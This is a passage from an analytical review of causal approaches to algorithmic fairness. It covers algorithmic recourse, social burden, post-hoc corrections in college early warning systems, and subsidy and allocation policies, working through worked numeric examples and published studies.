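Language models raise a further problem, because a single answer may contain several attributes that influence one another. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who needs fictional job applicants to test an employment service. She asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment status and salary. Education is both part of the output and a mediator between sex and salary. The analyst may want to remove the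 direct effects of sex on employment and salary while keeping any difference that arises through education.

The system first picks out the attributes in the request, estimates their distribution from survey data, and obtains a causal graph from a library or a language model. It then asks the user which effects to remove and adjusts the estimated distribution accordingly. Finally, it draws a set of attributes from the adjusted distribution and instructs the language model to write a story that contains them.

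They tested the system with four models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on three American surveys and one artificial population. When they removed all three types of effect, the gap between groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed the path through education in the artificial population, part of the salary gap remained, as intended.

The language models themselves did not become fairer. The system chooses the education, job and salary before the model writes the story, so the test mainly shows that all four models can follow instructions. This also makes the system practical, because it works with models whose internals the user cannot see. But it controls only the attributes on the list, and Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that a story could still contain stereotypes. The user also needs suitable population data and a credible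 graph.

### When an institution cannot change the model

Many organisations buy their classifiers and can adjust only the output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined what such adjustments can achieve in early warning systems, which colleges use to find students at risk of dropping out. They had 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Since they could not experiment on the vendor's system, they built a replica, treated it as a black box, and applied six published corrections to its predictions. None of the six uses a structural causal model.

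The table shows three of these corrections for domestic and international students. The students counted as missed in the last column are struggling but never appear on an adviser's list, because the system wrongly predicts that they will succeed.

| Correction | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|
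| None | 75.6% | 91.6% | 56.3% |
| Relabel borderline cases in favour of the disadvantaged group | 71.3% | 92.1% | 58.2% |
| Reverse predictions that seem biased | 75.6% | 95.6% | 77.3% |
| Set separate cut-offs to equalize the groups | 47.0% | 43.6% | 8.7% |

The first two corrections widened the gap because the researchers' versions of both methods treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged, when these students already had the more favourable predictions. The separate cut-offs brought the groups close together and missed few struggling students, but they flagged more than half of all students, and the college's advisers can deal with only roughly 8–25%. Half of the international students who went on to succeed would have received a warning.

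McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve dashboard figures while leaving students with the same errors or worse ones. The exact percentages come from a replica at one college and may not apply elsewhere. But the mistake about who was disadvantaged could easily happen at other colleges, because the methods had no information about why the groups differed.

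A causal correction could also work from outside the vendor's system. The method of Generali Lince and colleagues, for instance, needs only the predictions, each student's group and an estimate of V. The college would have to estimate V itself, without knowing how the vendor's model uses its inputs. It would also have to use the existing label, which counts students who transfer to another college as failures, along with those who run out of money.

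### The world behind the prediction

Silva raises a criticism of counterfactual fairness that he considers better than the technical ones. A business owner who applies for a loan may face prejudice from customers because of the owner's ethnicity. A counterfactually fair predictor takes into account how the business would do without that prejudice, but the customers will still be prejudiced after the bank pays out the loan. Silva asks whether the bank is doing the applicant a favour if the risk of failure is real. The same question arises for a student with a disability who wins a place on a demanding course and then faces the same obstacles as before.

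He proposes that institutions should bear more of the consequences of failure. Public or charitable funds could cover part of a borrower's losses, and universities could make it easy for students to transfer to courses that suit them better. No choice of classifier inputs or thresholds can replace these measures.

In the lending example, the counterfactually fair rule increases the number of loans to group 0 from 100 to 200, but defaults in that group rise from 40 to 90. The equation X := 2A + U₂ still holds, so next year's applicants from group 0 will again earn 2 units less than they would have earned in group 1.

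## What is missed when fairness is checked only at the classifier?

The tests described so far compare the decisions, scores or errors that people receive. They leave out recourse, the steps a rejected applicant can take to get a favourable decision, such as earning or saving more and applying again. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that a classifier can pass all the usual tests even when the minimum effort needed for recourse is much greater for one group than for another. Their argument for looking beyond the classifier starts from this result.

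### The credit-card example

A bank decides who gets a credit card by income alone. X is a person's income relative to the average, here in units of 10,000 dollars, and U is a background term drawn from a standard normal distribution. The bank approves everyone with an above-average income, and in this example that is always the right decision:

X := (2 − A)U

Y = Ŷ := 1 if X > 0, otherwise 0

Incomes have a variance of 4 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The classifier passes every test:

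- **Demographic parity:** the bank approves half of each group.
- **Equalized odds:** the bank makes no errors in either group.
- **Calibration:** every prediction is correct, whichever group the person belongs to.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** X always has the same sign as U, so nobody's decision would change if they belonged to the other group.

But rejected people in group 0 are further from approval. When a normal distribution is centred on the cut-off, people below the cut-off miss it by about 0.80 standard deviations on average. The average shortfall is therefore 1.60 in group 0 and 0.80 in group 1, or $16,000 and $8,000.

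The bank cannot fix this by moving a single cut-off, because the average shortfall stays larger in group 0 unless the bank approves everyone or no one. Separate cut-offs could equalize the averages, but the bank would have to lower group 0's cut-off to about $36,000 below average income. It would then approve 96% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) warn in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalized groups and can even leave every group worse off. Rejecting everyone to equalize recourse would be an extreme case.

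In this example, group 0 is not necessarily worse off overall. Its approved members are also further above the cut-off, by an average of $16,000 compared with $8,000 in group 1.

### The argument in steps

Von Kügelgen and colleagues' case for studying the larger system has four premises:

1. A classifier can pass the usual tests even though rejected members of one group must do much more than those of another to be approved.
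2. This difference is unfair, because equal opportunity requires that similar people can reach the same goal with similar effort.
3. The difference can come from the data-generating process, in which case there may be no acceptable way to remove it by changing the classifier.
4. A causal model of that process can represent both the source of the difference and the alternatives to changing the classifier.

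The credit-card example proves premise 1, but it relies on yes-or-no decisions, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the bank gave each person a probability of approval that rose smoothly with income. Someone in group 0 with U = −1 has an income of −2, and would have had an income of −1 in group 1. Under a standard logistic curve, her chance of approval would be 12% in group 0 and 27% in group 1, which violates counterfactual fairness. An auditor who tested scores as well as decisions would notice a problem.

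Premise 2 is a moral claim, and it depends on who counts as similar. Two applicants with an income of −1 both need to earn $10,000 more, whichever groups they belong to. The unfairness appears only if we compare people with the same background term. Loftus and colleagues offer some support for that comparison by arguing that it is intuitively unfair for people to have different outcomes because of factors outside their control, and by citing studies in which most participants favoured redistribution that took people's degree of control into account. The people in group 0 did not choose a society in which their incomes vary more. But a bank that cares only about present income could reject Premise 2 without making a factual error.

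### Why the cost of recourse depends on causes

In 2019, Gupta and colleagues proposed equalizing the average distance between rejected people and the decision boundary across groups. This distance doesn't account for how changing one feature can affect others. For example, a higher income usually leads to higher savings.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings, in thousands of dollars, add up to at least 10. Two applicants each have an income of 4 and savings of 3, so both are short by 3. In group 0, each extra dollar of income adds 50 cents to savings. In group 1, where people pay less rent, each extra dollar adds a dollar.

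| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to the boundary | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Rise in income needed | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Resulting rise in savings | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The distances are equal, but the applicant in group 0 needs a third more extra income.

Causal recourse takes such effects into account. An action θ is an intervention that sets one or more features to new values. Write v for a person's present record and v(θ) for the record they would have after the action, with the same background terms. The cost of recourse is

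r(v) = the minimum of cost(θ; v) over all feasible actions θ for which h(v(θ)) = 1.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues define two kinds of fairness with this quantity. Recourse is fair at the group level if the average r among rejected people is the same in every group. It is fair at the individual level if each person's r would be the same had they belonged to any other group.

Group-level fairness does not guarantee individual fairness. In the coin-toss admissions example from the second section, half of each sex gets in, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different. If all rejected applicants are equally far from admission, the average distance from admission is the same for both sexes. But had their sex been different, each admitted applicant would have been that far from admission, and each rejected applicant's distance would have been zero.

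Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee fair recourse of either kind. In the credit-card example, the woman with U = −1 would be rejected in either group, but she needs $20,000 more income in group 0 and would need $10,000 more in group 1. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) attributes such cases to differences in the causal structure of the groups' features. The savings example has such a difference.

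A designer can guarantee individually fair recourse if the classifier uses only variables that are not descendants of A and if changing a person's group would not alter which actions are feasible or how difficult they are. The second condition fails if, for example, members of one group are discouraged from taking a certain job.

### What the simulations found

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data with a two-valued A and three other features, one of which A did not influence. They trained each classifier on 500 people, measured its accuracy on 3,000 others, and calculated recourse for 50 rejected people from each group. The table shows one setting, in which the features do not influence one another and the labels follow a linear rule.

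| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in average distance | Gap in average cost | Largest individual gap in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A and all features | 86.5% | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| Trained to equalize distance | 68.1% | 0.04 | 0.28 | 1.36 |
| Uses only the feature that A does not influence | 65.5% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Uses that feature and the background terms of the others | 86.5% | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

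The classifier trained to equalize distance did so, but its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points and large differences remained for individuals. The same method reduced accuracy by less than one point when the labels followed a nonlinear rule.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the accuracy in the last row an upper bound, because they gave the classifier the true background terms. A real lender would have to infer those terms, so it might not achieve the fairness for individuals shown in that row without losing accuracy.

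Even as an upper bound, 86.5% seems too high. The paper's appendix gives the log-odds of a favourable label as 2(A + U₁ − U₂ + U₃), where A is −1 or 1 and the other terms are independent standard normal variables. A classifier given all four variables can be right about 87% of the time, but one without access to A can reach only about 78%. The gap in average cost should also be close to zero, since the inputs have the same distribution in both groups. Information about A may have reached this classifier by mistake. If so, individual fairness lowers accuracy by about nine percentage points in this setting.

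The method also limits recourse, because nobody can change their background terms. A rejected person can succeed only by changing the one feature that A does not influence, and the credit-card example has no such feature. A classifier that used U instead of income would approve exactly the same people, and those it rejected would have equal recourse only because none of them could do anything to change the decision.

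### Recourse in census data

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also ran a small study on the Adult census data, in which a favourable prediction is an income above $50,000. They divided people into eight groups by sex, age (under 38 or not) and nationality (US or not), and adopted a causal graph from earlier papers. Their classifier ignored these three attributes and was 78.4% accurate. They took ten rejected people from each group and used the causal model to create seven counterfactual versions of each person, one for every other group. For each version, they then searched for the easiest action that would lead to a favourable prediction. Actions could change education, type of employer, occupation or weekly hours.

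The largest gap in average cost between two groups was 33.32, between older American women and older women of other nationalities. On average, a person's cost differed from that of their counterfactual versions by 24.32. The largest individual gap, 61.53, was for an older married woman from outside the US, a high-school graduate who worked 25 hours a week without pay. Her lowest-cost action was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67.0. Had she been an older American man, the advice would have been to get a professional degree and work in the private sector, at a cost of 5.5.

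These numbers are not a realistic measure of effort. The study defines cost as the straight-line distance between old and new values, so one extra weekly hour counts as much as one extra level of education. A professional degree therefore has a low cost, even though it takes years. The woman's cost of 67 is the rise from 25 weekly hours to 92, which would mean working more than 13 hours every day. If the study had counted work in blocks of ten hours, the same advice would have had a cost of 6.7.

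The study shows that a classifier that ignores sex, age and nationality can still lead to very different advice for otherwise comparable people. It provides little evidence about how large these differences are in the wider population, because it has only ten people per group and relies on an assumed causal graph.

### Counting everyone who bears the cost

The average cost among rejected people does not account for how many people in each group are rejected. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with one of von Kügelgen and colleagues' artificial datasets. The classifier trained to equalize distance rejects a much larger share of one group, so that group's members bear a higher cost on average, even though the classifier appears to treat the groups alike if we look only at rejected people.

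Barrainkua and colleagues are particularly concerned about qualified people whom the classifier rejects, who then have to change something about themselves to make up for its error. A group's social burden is the share of its qualified members who are rejected, multiplied by their average cost of recourse. The following figures are for the lending example from the first section, where the bank approves incomes of at least 3.

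| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall, all rejected applicants | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of reliable borrowers rejected | 67% | 19% |
| Average shortfall, rejected reliable borrowers | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Social burden | 1.22 | 0.19 |

The average shortfall is twice as large in group 0, but the social burden is more than six times as large. Social burden can also miss differences between groups, as in the credit-card example, where it is zero for both groups because the bank never rejects a qualified person.

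To reduce the burden, Barrainkua and colleagues repeatedly retrain the classifier, each time giving extra weight to the qualified people who bear the largest burden. Their method, called MISOB, does not require anyone's protected attributes. They compared it on the Adult data with an ordinary classifier and with a correction that equalizes true positive rates (the shares of qualified people approved). The table shows the burden on the worst-off racial group, with recourse calculated in three ways.

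| Classifier | Random search | Gradient search | Search among typical profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.56 | 1.28 | 6.25 |
| Equal true positive rates | 4.96 | 1.55 | 11.20 |
| MISOB | 3.01 | 0.79 | 4.03 |

All the classifiers were 80–82% accurate. Equalizing the true positive rates seems to have increased the burden, but the rise is clear only in the last column because this method's results varied widely between runs. The method was also a weak baseline in places. For men and women, it equalized the rates at zero. Comparing MISOB with the ordinary classifier is more informative. MISOB reduced the worst burden relative to that classifier in all nine combinations of groups and search methods.

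The results also show why equal burdens are a poor goal on their own. With random search, the gap in burden between racial groups rose from 0.03 to 0.85 under MISOB, but every group's burden fell.

This study supports part of the argument for examining the larger system, since testing only the classifier's decisions would miss much of the burden. But it weakens premise 3 as a general rule, because a better classifier removed much of the problem. MISOB does not use a causal model, so its costs leave out the effects of one feature on another.

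### Advice that some people cannot follow

A recommendation is useless to someone who cannot carry it out. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when people differ in which features they can change. They used artificial loan data with a known causal model, in which an applicant could in principle change their income, their savings, and the size and length of the loan. For each rejected applicant, they searched exhaustively for an action that would lead to both approval and a realistic financial profile.

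| Features the person can change | Share with a successful action | Average cost of successful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.057 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.070 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.078 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.077 |

These shares depend on requiring a realistic profile. A faster method that encouraged realistic profiles without requiring them found an action leading to approval for 84% of people who could change one feature, but only about a quarter of the resulting profiles counted as realistic.

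The average cost in the table hardly rises as the number of features falls from three to one, even though the search found no realistic route to a loan for most people in the last row. An auditor who compared only average costs could therefore conclude that two groups had similar recourse when many members of one group had no realistic option. Both definitions from von Kügelgen and colleagues depend on the set of feasible actions, so they can represent this problem in principle, but to apply them the auditor needs to know what each person can do.

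In another experiment, Budde and colleagues assigned race at random, so it had no influence on any feature in the data. They then made it affect which two features a person could probably change. Racial groups differed in both how difficult recourse was and how realistic the resulting profiles were. No test of the classifier's inputs and outputs could have predicted these differences, because race was unrelated to both.

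Budde and colleagues chose these constraints to illustrate the problem rather than collecting them from real applicants, so the experiment shows that such disparities are possible but not that they are common.

### Beyond recourse

Recourse is one example of a broader problem. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call it the framing trap, meaning a failure to model the whole system in which fairness matters. They distinguish three ways of drawing the boundary:

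- The **algorithmic frame** contains the model and asks how accurately it predicts labels from inputs.
- The **data frame** also questions the inputs and labels. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame.
- The **sociotechnical frame** adds the people and institutions that use the model.

Their main example is a tool that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Its designers might guarantee that its recommendations meet some standard of racial equality, but judges sometimes ignore them. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60% of black defendants and 60% of white defendants. If judges override 30% of these recommendations for black defendants and 10% for white defendants, they release 42% of black defendants and 54% of white defendants. The court's decisions then violate demographic parity, even though the tool's recommendations satisfy it.

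An SCM can represent the judge's decision as a node with arrows into it from the recommendation and from race. Von Kügelgen and colleagues extend the model in the other direction, to the causes of people's features and the effects of their actions. In both cases, the fairness that matters to people depends on several nodes, and the designer's guarantee covers only the classifier.

A fair tool does not guarantee a fair system, and that claim is enough for the argument. Selbst and colleagues go further and call it a category error to describe a tool as fair or unfair apart from its social context. This seems too strong. If a lender's classifier subtracts points from everyone in one group for no reason, we can criticize it without knowing what the loan officers do.

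Their critique also applies to causal models. They argue that there may be no mathematical definition that fully captures fairness, partly because whether a decision is legal often depends on how someone reached it. Firing an employee because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the result is identical. A causal graph can include the reasons for a decision if someone has recorded them, but it cannot show whether the people affected had a chance to object. A larger graph also does not settle whether an institution should be making a certain kind of decision at all. Some people object to detaining defendants for crimes they might commit, and would still object if every group faced the same risk of detention.

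### Objections to the wider view

An audit of a bank need not measure only what the bank can change. If it finds that rejected applicants in one group need twice as much extra income to get a loan as those in another, a public agency can use that information even if the bank cannot. There is still some reason to hold the bank responsible only for its classifier. The bank cannot change how much employers pay, and a regulator needs a specific organisation to hold responsible, because otherwise nobody might take on the job of fixing "the system".

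Besides the classifier, deployers also control the label, which records are collected, the rules for applying again, and when the classifier is replaced. Replacing it can make earlier advice to applicants worthless. For example, a bank might tell an applicant to raise her credit score by 50 points, then introduce a new model that rejects her even though she did. The usual solution is to give her more demanding advice that would still work under many possible future models. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, studied this practice on 39 datasets and found that it pushes people towards the typical behaviour of the majority and increases disparities between groups.

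A bank often has several equally accurate models to choose from. If it picks one that is consistent with the advice it has already given, applicants don't need as large a safety margin. The bank may not be able to honour all its earlier advice this way, since it has to use one model for everyone, but it takes on part of the burden instead of leaving all of it to applicants.

Choosing how to measure effort is a more serious difficulty. In the credit-card example, the groups' shortfalls differ in dollars, but each is 0.80 standard deviations of that group's income. If a given raise is easier to get in a group whose incomes vary more, the true difference in effort may be smaller than the dollar amounts suggest, or zero. The Adult study's result depends on how one weighs an hour of work against a year of education. In Barrainkua and colleagues' experiments, the burden under the same ordinary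 classifier ranged from 1.28 to 6.25 depending on how they calculated recourse.

An auditor can reduce this problem by looking for conclusions that hold under several measures. The burden varied between the three search methods, but MISOB had the lowest with each of them. Applicants could also provide information about their own costs. Budde and colleagues suggest asking them which features they cannot change and having them rank or rate the others by difficulty. They acknowledge that even a detailed ranking loses information, and that applicants might exaggerate their constraints if the system offers help to people with few options. Ignoring costs altogether is not neutral either, because it treats a person who is $1,000 short of approval the same as one who is $30,000 short.

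Talking about the larger system might help institutions avoid blame. A lender could present a graph in which low wages cause every rejection and conclude that only society needs to change. It could also leave out arrows that show its own role, such as the effect of its past refusals on people's credit records. Because the graph depends on the honesty of the people who draw it, an outside auditor should check it.

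Focusing on the classifier can also misplace blame. Standard recourse treats the classifier as fixed and identifies changes for the rejected person to make. Budde and colleagues warn that this can make structural constraints look like personal failings, especially when the person could never have followed the advice. With a model of the whole process, we can at least compare what the applicant, the lender and a public agency could each do.

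The lender's share can sometimes be estimated. On the Adult data, MISOB cut the burden on the worst-off racial group by 34–38% without lowering accuracy. A lender with similar results could not blame society for that part of the burden, because the lender could have removed it by training a different classifier.

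## Can unfairness be reduced by changing the system instead of the classifier?

A societal intervention changes the data-generating process and leaves the classifier as it is. A government might subsidise low incomes or pay for extra teachers in certain schools. Such a policy changes one or more equations in the SCM. The intervention do(X = 3) in the first section removed the arrow from A to income, but few real policies are that powerful. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018) therefore studies "soft" interventions, which change A's influence on an outcome without removing the path between them.

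### A subsidy for the worse-off group

In the credit-card example, where the cut-off is the average income, rejected members of group 0 are $16,000 short on average, compared with $8,000 in group 1. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider paying a subsidy to some of group 0's poorer members. The old equation was X := (2 − A)U. The new ones are

T := 1 if A = 0 and U_T < p, otherwise 0

X := (2 − A)U + sT if U < t, otherwise (2 − A)U

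T indicates whether a lottery selected the person, and U_T is uniform between 0 and 1, so p is the share of group 0 selected. A selected person receives s if their background term U is below t. The lottery is useful when the budget is too small to give every eligible person a worthwhile amount.

The subsidy must not change any of the bank's decisions, so t cannot be above 0 and s cannot exceed −2t. The limit on s holds because the highest income among recipients is just below 2t, and a payment of −2t would raise it to the cut-off but not over it.

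In their main policy, p = 1, t = −0.75 and s = 1.5. Everyone in group 0 whose income is more than $15,000 below average receives $15,000. The effect on the average shortfall follows in three steps:

1. About 22.7% of group 0 have U below −0.75, so the subsidy costs 0.227 × 1.5 = 0.34, or $3,400 per member of the group.
2. The bank rejects half of group 0, so 45.3% of the rejected members receive the subsidy. Their average shortfall falls by 0.453 × 1.5 = 0.68.
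3. The new average is 1.60 − 0.68 = 0.92, compared with 0.80 in group 1.

The gap shrinks from about $8,000 to $1,200. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say the policy ensures that the effort required of rejected people in the two groups "is the same", which is slightly too strong, because no subsidy of this form can close the gap. With p = 1 and s = −2t, the reduction is 4|t| times the share of the normal distribution below t. This peaks at 0.68 when t is about −0.75, and a smaller p or s lowers it. Closing the gap would take a reduction of 0.80.

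| Policy for group 0 | Share of group paid | Cost per group member | Average shortfall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 if U is below −0.4 | 34% | $2,800 | $10,400 |
| $15,000 if U is below −0.75 | 23% | $3,400 | $9,200 |
| $24,000 if U is below −1.2 | 12% | $2,800 | $10,400 |
| Half of each rejected person's shortfall | 50% | $4,000 | $8,000 |

The first and third policies have the same cost and effect, although one pays a little to many people and the other pays a lot to a few. The last policy, which is outside the paper's family of policies, closes the gap completely for $600 more per member than the main one. It also treats individuals more consistently than the $15,000 subsidy, which gives nothing to someone who is $14,800 short but leaves someone who is $15,200 short with only $200 to find. With that subsidy, the woman with U = −1 from the previous section would need $5,000 more,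 although she would have needed $10,000 in group 1.

None of these payments gets anyone a credit card. An agency could instead spend the same $3,400 per member on moving the people closest to the cut-off above it, which would raise group 0's approval rate from 50% to 85%. The average shortfall among those still rejected would then rise to about $31,000, because only the poorest would remain. An agency that judged policies only by recourse would therefore reject this one, even though most of the people originally rejected would prefer it.

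### Dividing a limited budget

A subsidy programme often has to choose between many possible recipients. Kusner and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. Let Zᵢ be 1 if person or institution i receives help and 0 if not, let z be the full list of these choices, and let B be the number of recipients the budget allows. The planner chooses z to maximise

Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(z) | Aᵢ, Xᵢ], subject to Σᵢ Zᵢ ≤ B.

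The outcome Yᵢ depends on the whole list because help for one recipient can spill over to others.

This objective can favour people who are already privileged. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a subsidy for moving to a neighbourhood with good transport links:

Y := X + 100Z + 50ZA + U

Here Y is a person's income over the next ten years in thousands of dollars, X measures their qualifications, and U averages zero. Because of discrimination, moving adds $100,000 to the income of a minority member (A = 0) and $150,000 to that of a majority member (A = 1). If there is one subsidy and one candidate from each group, the planner gives it to the majority candidate whatever their qualifications, because X contributes the same amount to total income under either choice. The paper instead says that this result depends on the minority candidate being better qualified by less than 50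 units.

To prevent this, they limit how much anyone may benefit from belonging to their group. For each person in group a, and every other group a′, the plan must satisfy

E[Yᵢ(a, z)] − E[Yᵢ(a′, z)] < τ,

where both averages are conditional on what the planner knows about that person. With the subsidy, the majority candidate would earn $50,000 more than he would have as a minority member. Any τ of 50 or less therefore rules him out. The minority candidate gets the subsidy, and the two candidates' total income is $50,000 lower than it could have been.

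A second version of the equation includes a spillover in which everyone without a subsidy loses $10,000 each time a majority member moves away with one, for example because local property prices fall. If more than five neighbours have no subsidy, these losses outweigh the extra $50,000, and even a planner who cared only about the total would choose the minority candidate. The bound on privilege does not account for these losses because it only compares a person's outcome with the one they would have had in another group.

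Some advantages also remain however help is allocated. If Y := A + Z + U, members of group 1 are always 1 unit better off because of their group, whoever receives help. No allocation can satisfy a bound below 1 on this advantage, so the planner needs a different kind of intervention.

### Calculus teachers in New York

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on data from 345 New York City high schools. They imagined that the federal Department of Education would pay for calculus teachers at 25 schools to increase the share of students who take a college entrance exam. They classified each school as black, Hispanic or white based on the majority of its students. In their model, students can also take courses at nearby schools, but benefit less if the school is farther away.

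Without the bound, all 25 teachers went to majority-white schools. With a tight bound (τ = 0.046), they went to majority-black and majority-Hispanic schools, some in poor areas such as the North Bronx. With a looser bound (τ = 0.084), more majority-white schools and fewer majority-black schools received teachers.

These results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about where teachers would help most. The study starts from the fictional assumption that no school offers calculus yet. Its equation for exam-taking includes race, counsellors and advanced courses but not family income. Wealthy schools may offer calculus and also have many students who would take the exam anyway. The estimated benefit of calculus could then include the effect of wealth, and the unbounded plan would send teachers to schools where they made little difference.

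### Targeting the disparity directly

A bound on privilege does not guarantee that the gap between groups will shrink. In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) make reducing the gap the objective. They estimate how each plan would affect each group separately and choose the plan that leaves the smallest gap. In their invented example, an employer can host a booth at one of two universities' career fairs, and the application rates of two gender groups differ by about 8 percentage points. The employer should choose the second university, because a booth there would reduce the gap to 6 points, while one at the first would leave it at about 8.

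This approach requires estimating the causal effect of the booth but not of gender. Similarly, a school planner does not have to estimate what a school's results would have been if its students had been a different race.

Bynum and colleagues repeated the calculus study with newer data on 490 schools, 100 of which could receive funding. About 25% of Black and Hispanic students took an entrance exam, compared with 40% of Asian students. The table shows the relative change in the share of students taking the exam for five of the seven racial groups in the data. The disparity index adds up the gaps between all pairs of groups and is 1.429 with no intervention.

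| Plan | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian | Two or more races | All students | Disparity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest disparity | +1.76% | +0.24% | +0.42% | +0.10% | −1.35% | +0.66% | 1.386 |
| Smallest disparity, no group worse off | +1.78% | +0.54% | +0.74% | +0.11% | 0.00% | +0.85% | 1.394 |
| Highest total, with privilege bound | +1.20% | +0.69% | +1.46% | +0.63% | +0.43% | +0.95% | 1.435 |
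| Highest total, no bound | +1.21% | +0.72% | +1.48% | +0.63% | +0.47% | +0.97% | 1.435 |

The privilege bound reduced the total benefit by only about 2%, but it achieved little. Even at the tightest feasible setting, each group gained almost as much as without the bound, and disparity rose slightly above its original level. The plan that minimised disparity without making any group worse off reduced the total benefit by 13%, but Black students gained about 50% more than under the unbounded plan, and disparity fell.

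The first row shows why it is useful to require that no group be made worse off. Without this condition, a planner could reduce a gap by harming a group that is doing well. But it is hard to see why extra calculus teachers would discourage multiracial students from taking an exam, so the 1.35% fall may be an artefact of the fitted model.

All of these effects are small. A relative increase of 1.78% on a rate of 25% is less than half a percentage point, and even the most effective plan reduces disparity by only 3%. If the model is right, calculus teachers would help little however the planner distributes them. The method also selected a noticeably different set of schools when Bynum and colleagues divided students by gender as well as race.

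### Why lenders may withhold advice

The subsidy for group 0 assumes that rejected people know how to get approved. Chen, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, point out that a lender may prefer not to tell them, because advice reveals something about how the classifier works, and applicants who share it online help others misreport their finances.

In this model, the lender gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 from each default. Each rejected applicant either improves by following the lender's advice or misreports by copying the details of a successful applicant, whichever costs less, and does nothing if both cost at least 1. Only improving makes the applicant more likely to repay. A subsidy α reduces the cost of improving from c to (1 − α)c but leaves the cost of misreporting unchanged. If improving costs an applicant 0.8 and misreporting costs 0.5, the applicant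 will misreport without a subsidy but improve with one of more than 37.5%.

Chen and colleagues prove that larger subsidies lead more people to improve, provided the set of publicly known profiles stays the same. They also simulated the model on law-school, census and German credit data. When the lender gave advice to more people, the share who improved generally fell and the share who misreported rose. Subsidies counteracted this, and when improvement was free, nearly everyone chose it.

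But a small subsidy can widen the gap between groups. Suppose that improvement costs 1.2 in group 1 and 2.0 in group 0, and nobody can misreport. Without a subsidy, nobody improves. A 30% subsidy lowers the costs to 0.84 and 1.40, so everyone in group 1 improves and nobody in group 0 does. A 60% subsidy lowers them to 0.48 and 0.80, and both groups improve. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, weak subsidies likewise mainly helped people whose costs were already low. Chen and colleagues chose the costs at random rather than measuring them, so their simulations can't be used to estimate how large a real subsidy would have to be.

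### Limited places

Recourse can also fail when too many people follow the advice. If a bank can issue only 100 more cards and 150 applicants reach its threshold, 50 of them will be refused despite their effort. In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) imagine a central planner who assigns rejected applicants to lenders with limited capacity, favoring matches that require less effort.

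One experiment tested this with 200 rejected people and 15 classifiers standing in for lenders, using a credit dataset and COMPAS. There was a place for everyone, but not always at the lender whose requirements were easiest for that person to meet. On the credit data, the best assignment achieved 84% of the welfare possible with unlimited places at every lender, and on COMPAS it achieved 83%. Letting the planner move places between lenders inevitably raised both figures to 100%, because the planner could create a place for each person at their preferred lender. More informatively, the planner still achieved 95% on the credit data and 93% on COMPAS when moving places carried a penalty.

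A planner who maximises total welfare tends to favour people who need little help. On the COMPAS data, Khotanlou and colleagues changed the objective to give more weight to the worst off. This doubled the lowest welfare score among people with a place, from 0.06 to 0.12, and reduced total welfare by only 3.4%. The score does not cover people without a place, who would be the main concern if places were scarce.

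### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

These allocation studies all rely on simulated policies. Wisconsin provides field evidence on the related question of whether schools need individual predictions to direct help to the right students. The state's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined its scores for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

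The system was good at ranking students by risk. Nearly 97% of the students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high-risk. To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. These students were almost alike, so any difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the label and the help that followed.

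The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the effect could be zero or substantial. A rise of 5 points is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. A weak effect would not be surprising, because the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which also reports that the state did not systematically record what schools did.

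The scores also gave students at equal risk different rankings depending on their race. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, White students had a score of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have helped the White students first. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this widened the racial gap in graduation.

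A simpler proposal is to direct help using only information about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local poverty. Among students in the same school environment, individual characteristics such as test scores were only weakly related to graduation. Adding them to the model made it slightly more accurate but did not identify a group that would benefit more from help. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, or roughly 650 students a year, based on about 65,000 students in each year group and a graduation rate of 90%.

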